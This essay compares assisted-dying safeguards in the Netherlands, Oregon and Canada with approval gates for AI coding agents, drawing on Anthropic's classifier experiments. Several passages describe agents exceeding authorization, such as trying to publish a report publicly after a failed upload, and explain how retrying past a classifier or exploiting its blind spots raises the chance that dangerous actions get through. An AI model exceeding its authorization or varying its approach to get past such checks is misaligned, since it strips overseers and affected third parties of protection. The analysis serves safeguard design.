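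Zhao and colleagues would also let an agent act despite a doubt if it told the user while the action could still be undone. They tried this with 13 earlier agents by adding a way to restore the record. Agents that had been holding back became more willing to act, but most didn't mention the doubt. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs. An undo is much less useful if the only person who would use it doesn't know anything might be wrong.

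Users' own words helped when they stated a belief that the agent could check. In another set of tasks, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder that, according to the record, contained one file. Among 27 earlier agents, adding "It is empty" to the request cut the share that went ahead from 67% to 28%. When the claim was true, adding it raised the share from 83% to 95%. The extra sentence made agents less likely both to go ahead wrongly and to hold back needlessly. Similarly, a doctor learns more by asking a patient to explain the prognosis than by asking whether she understood it.

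This doesn't work for every belief. Telling 18 earlier agents that there was only one reservation raised the rate at which they cancelled the one they could see from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims about the record they were about to change but accepted claims about other records without checking.

### Who bears the loss

In a customer-service simulation, Zhao and colleagues added a second shopper with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. When the search returned the second shopper's account first, 13 earlier agents changed that account or used its payment method in 23% of conversations, and revealed that shopper's data in 93%. Two of the newest models still made a wrong change in about one conversation in five.

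The shopper's request was genuine, but the person harmed was someone else, who had asked for nothing and didn't know about the conversation. A search tool that withheld the account until the user gave a matching street address prevented this harm. With this tool, agents made no wrong changes and finished about as many tasks as when there was no stranger, provided that the user knew the address and told the truth.

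The loss in assisted dying falls mainly on the person who asks. Families also grieve, and *An examination and proposed theoretical model of risk and protective factors*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 13% of 85 bereaved relatives and friends had post-traumatic stress disorder. That study had no comparison group. The only study in the review that had one found that grief did not differ significantly from grief after a natural death. Relatives have no veto, because the life is the patient's own. Oregon doctors must recommend that patients tell their next of kin, but can't turn down a request because the patient declines to do so.

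An agent's principal often has no claim to what the agent will destroy comparable to a person's claim over their own life. Suppose a clinic manager tells an agent to delete the records of everyone who hasn't visited for five years, to save storage. She has authority over the database, knows that the deletion is permanent, and nobody has tampered with the agent, so her request is genuine. But a former patient may need those records for treatment next year, and the manager can't consent to that loss for him.

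Asking her to confirm the deletion would only produce another genuine "yes". To pass the gate, she must show what entitles her to impose this loss on the patients. They might have agreed to it, or a law or contract might allow the clinic to delete records after five years. Otherwise, someone responsible for protecting the patients' interests would have to approve. If she has none of these, the agent should leave the records alone, however clearly she repeats the instruction.

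A genuine request isn't enough in assisted dying either. A Dutch doctor must also be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable and that there is no reasonable alternative. But those conditions protect the person making the request, who can answer questions and withdraw it. The clinic's former patients can do neither, so the gate has to check their interests without waiting for them to object.

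## Obtaining an independent second opinion

The Netherlands, Oregon and Canada all require a second clinician to assess a request for assisted dying. The first may be too close to the patient after years of treating her, or may have met her too recently to know enough. A second assessment helps only if the clinician can notice what the first one missed. Someone who reads the same notes, trusts the same colleague and expects to agree adds little to the first assessment.

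### Choosing the assessor

Most Dutch doctors get their second opinion from SCEN, a network of doctors whom the Royal Dutch Medical Association trains to assess euthanasia requests. The training takes three days, and members should meet colleagues three times a year to discuss their work (Bergman, Pasman and Onwuteaka-Philipsen, 2020, *Complexities in consultations in case of euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide*). To stay certified, they must also carry out at least 20 consultations every five years (*Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice).

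The Dutch review committees, known as the RTE, prefer that a duty roster assign the consultant, so that the doctor doesn't pick one. Under the RTE's 2022 code, the two doctors can't be relatives, share a practice or have financial ties, and the consultant can't be the doctor's trainee or patient. Doctors who regularly act as consultants for each other may not count as independent. If both members of a couple ask to die, each needs a different consultant, and both consultants must be satisfied that neither partner is pressuring the other.

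The consultant should preferably talk to the patient alone. One SCEN doctor told Bergman and colleagues about a patient who coped well in conversation while relatives were there, but whose dementia became very clear once doctor and patient were alone. In 2025 the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie faulted a doctor for being present at the consultation.

The table compares the Dutch rules with Oregon's statute and Canada's Criminal Code.

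| | Netherlands | Oregon | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | Usually a duty roster | The prescribing doctor refers the patient | No national system |
| Independence | No family, work or financial ties to the doctor; not the patient's relative, friend or recent doctor | No comparable test, but the assessor must be qualified to diagnose the disease | Neither clinician supervises or mentors the other, or knowingly benefits from the death |
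| What the assessor does | Sees the patient and reports on four of the due care criteria | Examines the patient and the records, and confirms the diagnosis, prognosis, capacity and free choice | Gives a written opinion on all the eligibility criteria |
| If the assessor disagrees | The doctor may go ahead but must justify it | No prescription unless another doctor confirms | No procedure unless another practitioner confirms |

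The Dutch consultant formally has the least power, because she only gives advice. According to RTE's *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, a doctor who rejects that advice needs convincing arguments and will have to present them to the review committee afterwards. In Oregon and Canada, a consultant's refusal to confirm stops the process, but only until someone else provides the confirmation.

### What Dutch consultants conclude

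SCEN doctors carried out an estimated 10,350 consultations in 2022, according to Pasman and Onwuteaka-Philipsen's *De kerngetallen uit de spiegelinformatie van SCEN 2022*. The doctors judged that the case met the criteria in 91% of consultations and did "not (yet)" meet them in the other 9%, roughly 930. The share of negative judgments was 8% for both cancer and psychiatric illness, 15% for dementia, and 37% for the few patients with no serious condition. Only 58% of SCEN doctors answered the survey, so these figures are approximate.

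A "not yet" can mean that the consultant came too early, for example because the patient wanted to know in advance whether euthanasia would be possible. The doctor can then wait and call the consultant again, ask someone else, or turn the request down. The survey doesn't follow the patients, so it can't show how often each happens. Doctors reported 8,720 cases of euthanasia that year, according to RTE's *Annual report 2022*, about 1,600 fewer than the estimated number of consultations. But the gap also includes patients who died first, changed their minds, or saw a consultant twice.

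Consultants gave a positive judgment in 78% of consultations in 2004 and 93% in 2021, according to *25 jaar SCEN-artsen spiegelen*, a set of conference slides (Onwuteaka-Philipsen and Pasman, 2022). Doctors may have learned to call a consultant only when a case is ready, or consultants may have become more lenient. The percentages alone fit either explanation.

In the same slides, an analysis of the 2006–2009 surveys found that judgments varied with the patient's characteristics but not with the consultant's. Onwuteaka-Philipsen and Pasman take this as a sign that consultants judge uniformly. That is reassuring for a patient who can't choose her consultant, but consultants who judge alike can also make the same mistakes.

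The SCEN network seems to have improved how doctors carry out consultations. An early evaluation listed seven features of a good consultation, such as the consultant not knowing the patient beforehand, discussing alternatives and writing a report. Of the SCEN consultations, 89% had at least six of these features, compared with 48% of consultations by other consultants. The features describe the procedure, so a consultant can follow all seven and still reach the wrong conclusion.

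Many consultants also arrive after the doctor has made up his mind. Bergman and colleagues analyzed surveys covering 936 consultations in 2016 and 2017. Before the consultation, the doctor had already promised the patient euthanasia in 23% of cases and had decided to grant it in another 46%. A consultant who says no after such a promise is asking a colleague to break his word to a dying person. When SCEN doctors described their hardest consultation of 2015, 8.9% said other health professionals had pressured them or failed to understand their doubts. Such pressure is presumably rarer in ordinary consultations.

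### Psychiatric cases in which doctors disagreed

Disagreement is easier to study in psychiatric cases, because the review committees publish many of them and several doctors are usually involved. Kim, De Vries and Peteet (2016), in *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands 2011 to 2014*, read the 66 case summaries then online and coded their contents. The doctors had disagreed in 16 cases (24%), and no independent psychiatrist had given an opinion in seven (11%). The review committees faulted the doctor in only one of the 66 cases.

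All 66 patients died by euthanasia or assisted suicide, so the disagreement didn't prevent the death in those 16 cases. But the 24% figure doesn't measure how often doctors disagree about psychiatric requests in general, since a disagreement that ended in a refusal would never have reached the committees. It also doesn't show which doctor was right. A cautious psychiatrist may have overlooked how many treatments had already failed, or a sympathetic one may have given up on the patient too soon.

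In every such case, the committees now expect the doctor to consult an independent psychiatrist, who may also serve as the SCEN consultant. According to RTE's *Annual Report* for 2023, a short standard report is enough only if the doctor, the psychiatrist and the consultant all agree on the diagnosis, the patient's capacity and the lack of alternatives, and the committee has no further questions. This is a sensible use of a second opinion, because disagreement leads to closer scrutiny even where nobody has a veto.

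### Asking until someone agrees

If one assessor refuses, the doctor or patient can look for another. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsuitable case. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* assessors approves it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% for three assessors and 41% for five. Real assessors tend to find the same cases difficult, so a plainly unsuitable request would have a lower chance of approval than this and a borderline one a higher chance. Either way, if one approval is enough, each extra attempt makes a wrongful approval more likely.

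The Dutch code lets a doctor consult someone else after a negative opinion, but he shouldn't keep searching until he finds a consultant who agrees. If he goes ahead, he must send every consultant's report to the review committee. The committee can therefore see any negative opinions, but only after the patient has died. In 2.9% of the hardest consultations of 2015, an earlier SCEN doctor had judged differently.

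The law in Oregon and Canada doesn't limit how many clinicians a patient may approach. Oregon's figures leave out failed attempts. Health Canada reports 1,327 findings of ineligibility, but warns that one person may appear in its figures several times, for instance by asking again after a refusal, so fewer people may have been found ineligible.

Banning further opinions would be a mistake, though. The first assessor may be wrong, may know little about the disease, or may object to assisted dying altogether. If assessors wrongly refuse 10% of eligible people, one independent further opinion would reduce wrong refusals to 1%. A better rule is to allow one more assessor, who must record her own view before reading the earlier refusal and then respond to it. She would judge more independently this way and still see the best available argument against approval.

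An AI agent can try again far more easily than a patient can. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a setting called auto mode replaces the human who approves each command with an action classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to finish the task. It has to stop and ask a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one test described there, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, since the classifier would probably block the same action for the same reason each time, but an agent that varies its approach makes the attempts more independent.

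### A few doctors with many cases

According to the Oregon Health Authority, one doctor wrote 101 of the state's 637 assisted-dying prescriptions in 2025, or 16%. Four others wrote at least 21 each, so the five doctors together wrote at least 185, or 29%. Of the 155 prescribing doctors, 110 wrote only one or two.

The pattern is similar in Canada, where 102 of the 2,266 practitioners in 2024 handled 38.0% of the cases in which death was reasonably foreseeable, or about 59 each. They also handled 27.2% of the cases in which death was not reasonably foreseeable, but only about two each. The practitioners with the most experience overall may therefore have little recent experience with these harder cases.

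It can be a good sign when a few doctors do most of the assessments. Many doctors don't want to take part, so patients end up with the few who do, and a doctor who assesses two patients a week will know the law and the drugs better than one who does it once in a career. The Dutch system aims for this. Its SCEN doctors averaged 17 consultations each in 2022, and one did 55.

It can also weaken independence. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a doctor who handles a hundred cases a year may come to rely on two or three consultants who rarely object, and those consultants may trust her so much that they stop checking. She may also see herself as an advocate for patients whom other doctors have turned away.

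A high number of prescriptions per doctor could reflect expertise or second opinions that aren't very independent. To tell which, a regulator would need to know which consultants each doctor used, how often they disagreed with the doctor, and what happened when they did. Oregon's summary lists about 240 consulting doctors, compared with 155 who prescribed, which suggests that second opinions are less concentrated than prescriptions. But it doesn't show how many consultants were used by the doctor who wrote 101 prescriptions.

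Review by action classifiers is much more concentrated. If one model reviews commands for all of a coding agent's customers, its developers can learn from millions of cases. But any kind of dangerous command that the model misses will get through for every customer.

### A thousand people and one classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that gave the same dangerous commands to people and to the company's classifier, as part of the case for making auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving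 it did no harm.

| | Human blocked | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

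This is approval fatigue, and Anthropic sees signs of it among its customers too, who approve 97% of permission prompts. That number proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests they will push back when the question is worth their attention. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, plans have an advantage over single prompts, because the user sees a plan once, before the work begins, and it shows what the steps are for.

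The experiment has several limits:

- The testers had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully, though she might also be busier and more used to clicking "approve".
- Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measures fatigue by comparing different people at different points and not by testing the same person repeatedly.
- Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment. A reviewer who blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.
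- The commands were clearly dangerous. The 89% may not hold for actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.
- Anthropic was testing its own product, and had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions.

These limits make the exact size of the gap between people and the classifier uncertain, but none makes it likely that people were better at this task. The classifier caught 800 commands that people approved, while people caught only six that it allowed.

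Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on a much smaller but more realistic set of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorized. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

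Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Another model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This only weakly supports the experiment, because users chose the setting themselves and may have used each one for different work, and because the figures cover only flagged sessions.

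### Errors that coincide

In the experiment, the human testers added little as a backup to the classifier because they rarely caught the commands it missed. They caught six of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the testers and classifier together would have caught about 953 commands instead of 943.

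The gap of ten commands, though small, matters for anyone deciding whether to add a human. The classifier alone caught 937, and having a person read every prompt as well added six. If every command were different, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. But Anthropic doesn't report how many distinct commands it used, and if many testers saw the same few, the 116 misses may come from only a handful. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

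Two AI models may share even more of their errors, because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure shouldn't be used in calculations about agents, because the models have since been superseded and were tested on exam questions rather than dangerous commands. Still, the results show that using a second model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

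If two classifiers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. If they have identical blind spots, the second adds nothing. The useful measure of a second assessor is therefore the share of the first one's misses that it catches, and its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that.

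Double-checks by people have had the same problem in medicine. In many hospitals, two nurses check certain drugs before giving them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that this prevents more errors than a single check. One reason may be that the checks often aren't independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in a children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* and found that they did most of the required double-checks, but usually one nurse had already told the other what to expect.

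Dutch doctors and consultants can also overlook the same rule. In 2022 the review committees faulted doctors in only 13 of 8,720 cases, but in each of those the second opinion either went wrong or failed to prevent the problem. In six, the main problem was the consultation itself. According to RTE's *Jaarverslag* for that year, nearly all the findings could probably have been avoided if the doctor and the consultant had checked the relevant parts of the code.

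### Designing a second check for an agent

A second assessor needs information that doesn't come through the first decision-maker. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't influence its verdict by claiming that a deletion is safe. The classifier got worse at spotting unauthorized actions when Anthropic let it read the explanations and the results of earlier tool calls. But without them, it may be unable to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one the agent made up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that don't depend on the agent's account, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Similarly, the Dutch consultant talks with the patient in private to check the facts for herself.

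The assessor should also be likely to make different mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which doesn't clearly authorize overwriting the project's history. The user is well placed to correct that kind of error because she knows what she meant. The gate should ask her whether she wanted the history overwritten, not just show her a line of code with an "approve" button. But as with the clinic's patient records, her answer isn't enough if someone else would bear the loss.

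The errors a second opinion can catch depend on which decisions it reviews. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, a quick filter examines each action, and a slower stage that reasons step by step reconsiders only the actions the filter blocked. In the tests, adding the slower stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. The slower stage could release blocked actions but could not catch anything the filter had let through. In Dutch practice, by contrast, a doctor normally calls a consultant only when seriously considering saying yes, so the consultant can prevent wrong approvals but never sees most of the wrong refusals. For irreversible actions, the second assessor should review approvals, and a separate appeal should deal with refusals.

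A human assessor can do this well only for a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so a person who reviewed only those would see about eight in every 1,000. That is few enough to read properly, whereas the testers' results suggest that attention has dropped considerably after 50. An assessor who sees too few cases may forget what a bad one looks like, which is presumably why SCEN doctors must keep doing a minimum number of consultations. A company could also plant an occasional harmless test case in the queue, as Anthropic's vendor did, and reduce a reviewer's load when she starts missing them.

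Finally, a refusal should cover the result of an action, whichever tool the agent uses next. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The classifier blocked this and referred the decision to the user. If it had blocked only that website, and not making the report public, the agent could have tried another. Anyone who wants to overrule a refusal should have to read the reason for it and put their name to the decision, as a Dutch doctor must when he goes against his consultant.

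## Setting a waiting period

Even when two clinicians agree that a request meets every criterion, the patient may have to wait. Lawmakers can adjust a waiting period more easily than any other safeguard, because they only have to change a number. Several legislatures have shortened theirs since 2020.

A wait can prevent a mistake in three ways:

- **The patient changes her mind.** Someone who asks on the day of a bad scan may feel differently a week later.
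- **New information arrives.** A different painkiller may work, or a test may show that the disease is less advanced than the doctor thought.
- **Someone else objects.** A daughter may know that her father is under pressure and tell the doctor.

A person may need only time to change their mind. But new information usually turns up only if someone is looking for it, and a relative can't object to a plan she hasn't heard about.

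Oregon's 15 days between spoken requests mainly give the patient time to reconsider, since nothing in particular has to happen in between. Canada requires 90 days when death is not reasonably foreseeable, which Health Canada describes as time to find out whether something other than the medical condition is causing the suffering, and whether treatment or services could relieve it. Relatives have no formal right to object in either place, though a wait gives them time to speak up. Of the people who died under Oregon's law in 2025 and for whom this is known, 94% had told their family about their decision.

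### Current waits

| Place | Minimum wait | Changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days between the two spoken requests, and 48 hours from the written request to the prescription | Exemption for patients close to death, from January 2020 |
| California | 48 hours between the two spoken requests | Cut from 15 days by a 2021 law, from January 2022 |
| Washington | 7 days between the two spoken requests | Cut from 15 days in 2023 |
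| Canada, death reasonably foreseeable | None | 10-day wait abolished in March 2021 |
| Canada, death not reasonably foreseeable | 90 days from the start of the first assessment | Introduced in March 2021 |
| Belgium | One month from the written request if death is not expected soon, otherwise none | None |
| Queensland, Australia | 9 days between the first and final requests | Law took effect in January 2023 |

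These waiting periods are hard to compare because they start at different points in the process. A minimum wait also affects only patients who would otherwise have moved faster. Canadians whose death was reasonably foreseeable had no compulsory wait in 2024, yet the median time from request to procedure was 15 days because assessments and scheduling take time. For those whose death was not reasonably foreseeable, the median was 118 days, and in 38 cases the assessment took more than a year.

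Opponents of assisted dying say the reductions weaken a safeguard. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) lists Washington's waiting period among the safeguards that the law's supporters once sponsored and later weakened. Supporters reply that eligible patients were dying before the wait ended. Both sides can be right about the same 15-day wait, because one patient may use it to reconsider while another dies before it ends.

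Canada abolished the 10-day wait in March 2021, which allows a rough test of how many people the wait had been stopping. Assisted deaths among people whose death was reasonably foreseeable rose by 36% in 2020, 32% in 2021 and 29% in 2022. If the wait had been stopping a large share of patients, growth should have jumped after it was abolished, but growth kept slowing.

This makes a large effect unlikely, but a gain of a few percent could easily be hidden in growth of around 30%. Clinicians could already shorten the old wait if death or loss of capacity was imminent, so the patients most at risk from the wait had a way to avoid it. The same amendments also let some patients consent in advance in case they lost capacity, which would have raised the number of deaths even if the wait had not changed. The effect of California's cut is no easier to isolate, because the same law also abolished a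 form that patients had to sign before taking the drug.

None of these totals can show whether someone who would have changed her mind on day eight died on day five.

### Oregon's exemption

Oregon's exemption applies when the doctor expects the patient to die within 15 days of the first spoken request. The figures below were the first published for each year, except the 2020 exemption count, which comes from BioEdge's *Oregon assisted suicide deaths continue to creep ahead*.

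| Year | People receiving prescriptions | Exempted | Share exempted | Median days from first request to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 370 | 75 | 20% | 34 |
| 2021 | 383 | 81 | 21% | 30 |
| 2022 | 431 | 109 | 25% | 30 |
| 2023 | 560 | 154 | 28% | 26 |
| 2024 | 607 | 179 | 29% | 25 |
| 2025 | 637 | 193 | 30% | 24 |

BioEdge puts the exempted share for 2020 at 30%, but it divided the number of exemptions by the number of deaths. Dividing by the number of prescriptions, as the official figures for later years do, gives 20%.

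The exemption probably allowed some people to get prescriptions who would previously have died waiting. In 2019, 296 people received prescriptions. In 2020, the total was 370 (Oregon Health Authority, *Oregon Death with Dignity Act*, 2021), including the 75 who were exempted. Without them, it would have been 295. Some of the 75 would presumably have qualified under the old rule, since the total had grown by 43 and 35 in the two previous years. The pandemic may also have affected how many people requested prescriptions. Later years are harder to interpret because Oregon opened the law to non-residents (Oregon Health Authority, *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2023 Data Summary*, 2024).

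The median time from first request to death was 47 days over 1998–2019, before anyone could skip the wait, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2021 Data Summary* (2022). By 2025 it had fallen to 24 days. The median for 1998–2023 was 39 days, but that period includes four years with the exemption.

The exemption could produce most of this fall even if no other patients moved faster, so the fall doesn't show that patients now get half as long to reconsider. Suppose 70 patients go through the ordinary wait. Their median time is that of about the 35th fastest. Now add 30 exempted patients who all die within the first 15 days. The median for all 100 is that of about the 20th fastest of the original 70, so it drops even though those 70 took just as long as before. The real figures are messier, because some exempted patients never take the drug and others would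 have outlived the wait. Separate medians for exempted and ordinary patients would show whether ordinary patients are moving faster, but the annual summaries don't give them.

The shortest time between first request and death did fall. Before 2020, everyone who died under the law did so at least 14 days after first asking. In 2025, at least one person died on the day they first asked.

Recent medians can also change as late reports come in. Oregon Health Authority's *2024 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2025) gave a median of 25 days for 2024, which the agency later revised to 27.

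The exempted share passed a quarter in 2022, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2022 Data Summary* (2023), and has risen every year since. Patients may be asking later in their illness, more doctors may have learned that the exemption exists, or doctors may have become more willing to predict that a patient has less than 15 days to live. If many exempted patients who didn't take the drug lived for another month, that would suggest the predictions were too pessimistic, but the summaries don't report this either. The London study of urgent-care plans found that even forecasts of "days" are sometimes wrong, so some of Oregon's exempted patients would probably have survived the wait.

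### Withdrawals and deaths in Canada

Canada's figures don't directly measure what waiting does. Of the 22,535 requests resolved in 2024, 692 (3.1%) ended because the person withdrew and 4,017 (17.8%) because the person died of another cause. These counts don't support treating the withdrawals as mistakes prevented, as someone who favours waits might, or the deaths as people failed, as an opponent might.

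| | Death reasonably foreseeable | Death not reasonably foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,399 | 1,233 |
| Withdrawn | 402 (2.0%) | 116 (9.4%) |
| Died of another cause first | 3,643 (17.9%) | 64 (5.2%) |
| Compulsory wait | None | 90 days |

Another 903 requests ended before anyone assigned a track.

More than 90% of the deaths were on the track with no compulsory wait, so a waiting period can't have caused them. The time went to assessments, scheduling and the patients' own decisions. People who never chose a date lived a median of 45 days after asking, while those who had asked or been referred too late lived a median of four days. At most, the 90-day rule could have contributed to the 64 deaths on the other track and to some of the 310 among people without a track. Even in those cases, the person might have died before the assessors finished, with or without the rule.

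The withdrawals are harder to interpret. People facing the 90-day wait withdrew nearly five times as often as the others, as one would expect if time lets people reconsider. But the two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the wait. People facing it usually have longer to live, so they have more treatments left to try and more reason to try them. Practitioners must also offer them consultations about other ways to relieve their suffering. Someone who withdraws after finally seeing a pain specialist may have done so because of the specialist's help rather than the wait.

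People close to death also have less opportunity to withdraw, because many die first. Excluding everyone who died of another cause raises the withdrawal rates to 2.4% and 9.9%, so these deaths explain little of the gap. The length of the process may explain more, since the median case on the slower track took about eight times as long. If people on both tracks changed their minds at the same steady daily rate, the longer process alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one Canada recorded.

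The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. Practitioners could record several reasons for each withdrawal:

- In 315 cases, the person accepted some other way of relieving the suffering, most often medication.
- In 196, the person learned more about assisted dying and decided against it.
- In 55, people who mattered to the patient didn't support the request.
- In 14, the consultations or a transfer to another place were too much trouble.

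The most common specific reasons involve new treatment or new information, and a waiting period provides neither unless someone uses it to inform the patient or arrange care. The 55 cases could include both people advised by a wise friend and people pressured by an overbearing relative. Counting every withdrawal as a success would be a mistake, because the people in the 14 cases may have wanted an assisted death as much as before.

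A fair test of a waiting period would compare similar patients who did and didn't have to wait, and would need a way to judge whether those who withdrew were glad they did. Patients who died without having to wait can't be interviewed for the comparison.

### Handgun waiting periods

Better evidence that a delay can prevent irreversible acts comes from American gun laws. Some states make buyers wait several days before collecting a handgun, and states have introduced and repealed these rules at different times. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared how gun deaths changed from 1970 to 2014 in states that altered their rules and in states that didn't. This comparison controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%.

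From 1994 to 1998 a federal law, the Brady Act, imposed a wait of up to five days on states that lacked a comparable system of their own. In the same study, gun homicides fell by a similar amount in the states that had to introduce a wait. Because these states hadn't chosen to do so, it is less likely that the results reflect states adopting waits when violence was about to fall anyway.

Other researchers have found smaller effects, particularly on homicide. Edwards, Nesson, Robinson and Vars (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, estimated that purchase delays cut firearm suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides and no significant change in homicides. Ludwig and Cook (2000), in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, also found no clear effect on homicide, though firearm suicides fell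 among people aged 55 and over. The Brady Act introduced background checks along with the waiting period, so their effects are hard to separate.

The suicide finding is better supported and more relevant. It suggests that having to wait a few days kept some people from killing themselves with a new gun, and most of them apparently didn't switch to another method.

The case for handgun waiting periods doesn't transfer easily to assisted dying. A handgun waiting period delays a buyer whose crisis may pass within hours and who might otherwise have been alone with the gun that evening. Someone who asks a doctor for help to die has usually been ill for months and has to see two clinicians, which takes time even without a required wait. A compulsory wait should prevent fewer impulsive acts where the rest of the procedure already slows people down.

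### Delayed execution in software

Engineers also build waiting periods into actions they can't undo, such as deleting encryption keys. Encrypted data can't be read without its key, so destroying the only copy of a key makes all the data that depends on it, including backups, permanently unreadable. AWS therefore requires customers of its key-management service to schedule a key's deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, with 30 as the default, and lets them cancel at any point before then.

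The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. If a payroll program still needs it, the program fails that week, while an engineer can still restore the key. The customer can also set an alarm that goes off when anything tries to use the key. The waiting period therefore tests the effects of deletion and can reveal that it would be a mistake. Assisted dying has no equivalent test, because death can't be reversed.

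A delay is much weaker if the agent can remove it. An agent told to free up space might delete a folder and then empty the trash if it has an administrator's permissions. Microsoft's key-storage service has a setting called purge protection that prevents this. Once a customer turns it on, nobody can permanently erase a deleted key until a retention period of 7 to 90 days has ended.

Delays can also be selective. British banks must normally send payments promptly, but since October 2024 they have been able to hold one for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank can use the time to investigate, and it must tell the customer about the delay and what it needs from them. Most customers never notice the rule because most payments don't raise suspicion. For agents, a selective delay like this is a better model than a fixed delay on every invoice, provided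 that the test for suspicion is reliable.

In all these designs, the wait prevents a mistake only if someone who could recognize the mistake hears about the action, learns what is wrong before time runs out, and can still cancel. The chance of preventing a mistake is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 80%, the wait prevents only 51% of mistakes. Doubling the wait may make the second step more likely, but it doesn't help if the notice goes to an address that nobody reads.

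Too many notices also bring back approval fatigue. An owner may read one notice a week about a pending deletion but will probably filter 60 a day into a folder.

Silence also has opposite effects in the two fields. An Oregon patient who says nothing more after her first request gets no prescription, because she has to ask again, whereas the deletion of a key goes ahead if its owner says nothing for 30 days. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for a principal's own old files, as long as someone has checked that the notices arrive. It is a bad rule when a third party would bear the loss, because most people like the clinic's former patients would never see a notice.

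### Asking an agent twice

Copying Oregon's rule literally would mean waiting 15 days after an agent first proposes deleting a folder, then asking whether it still wants to. A patient's second request is informative because she has had those days to reconsider, talk to her family and perhaps start a new drug. An AI model doesn't think about a task while it is paused. If nobody has changed the model or the information it has, its second answer comes from the same process as its first, however long the wait.

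The answers may still differ, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Asking twice and requiring "yes" both times could catch some careless errors, but an agent that has misread an instruction once will tend to misread it again. Any benefit comes from the repetition, so the principal doesn't need to wait before asking again.

A waiting period is useful to an agent when the software gives it new information at the end. Before deleting the folder, the agent could check whether anyone has opened it since the proposal, whether the backup still restores, and whether the owner has replied. The builder has to require these checks, because otherwise the agent may rely on what it read two weeks earlier. Waiting without checking can make things worse. If a colleague saves new work in the folder on day 10, a deletion that was harmless when the agent proposed it will destroy that work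 on day 15.

Unlike the agent, the human principal can calm down. A manager who has just lost an argument with a contractor might tell an agent to delete the contractor's project files, and regret it the next morning. The handgun studies are most relevant to cases like this, where a person gives an order in anger and the agent removes the effort that would have slowed her down. Waiting one night would do little harm. The agent should then ask her again, because asking itself again would be pointless.

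### Emergencies

Waiting does the most harm when the chance to act is about to disappear. Places that require a wait define that situation differently. Oregon exempts patients who are expected to die before the wait ends. Canada lets both assessors waive its 90-day wait if they agree that the person is about to lose the capacity to consent, since a patient can permanently lose the option while still alive. Assessors waived the wait for 50 people in 2024. Queensland accepts either reason.

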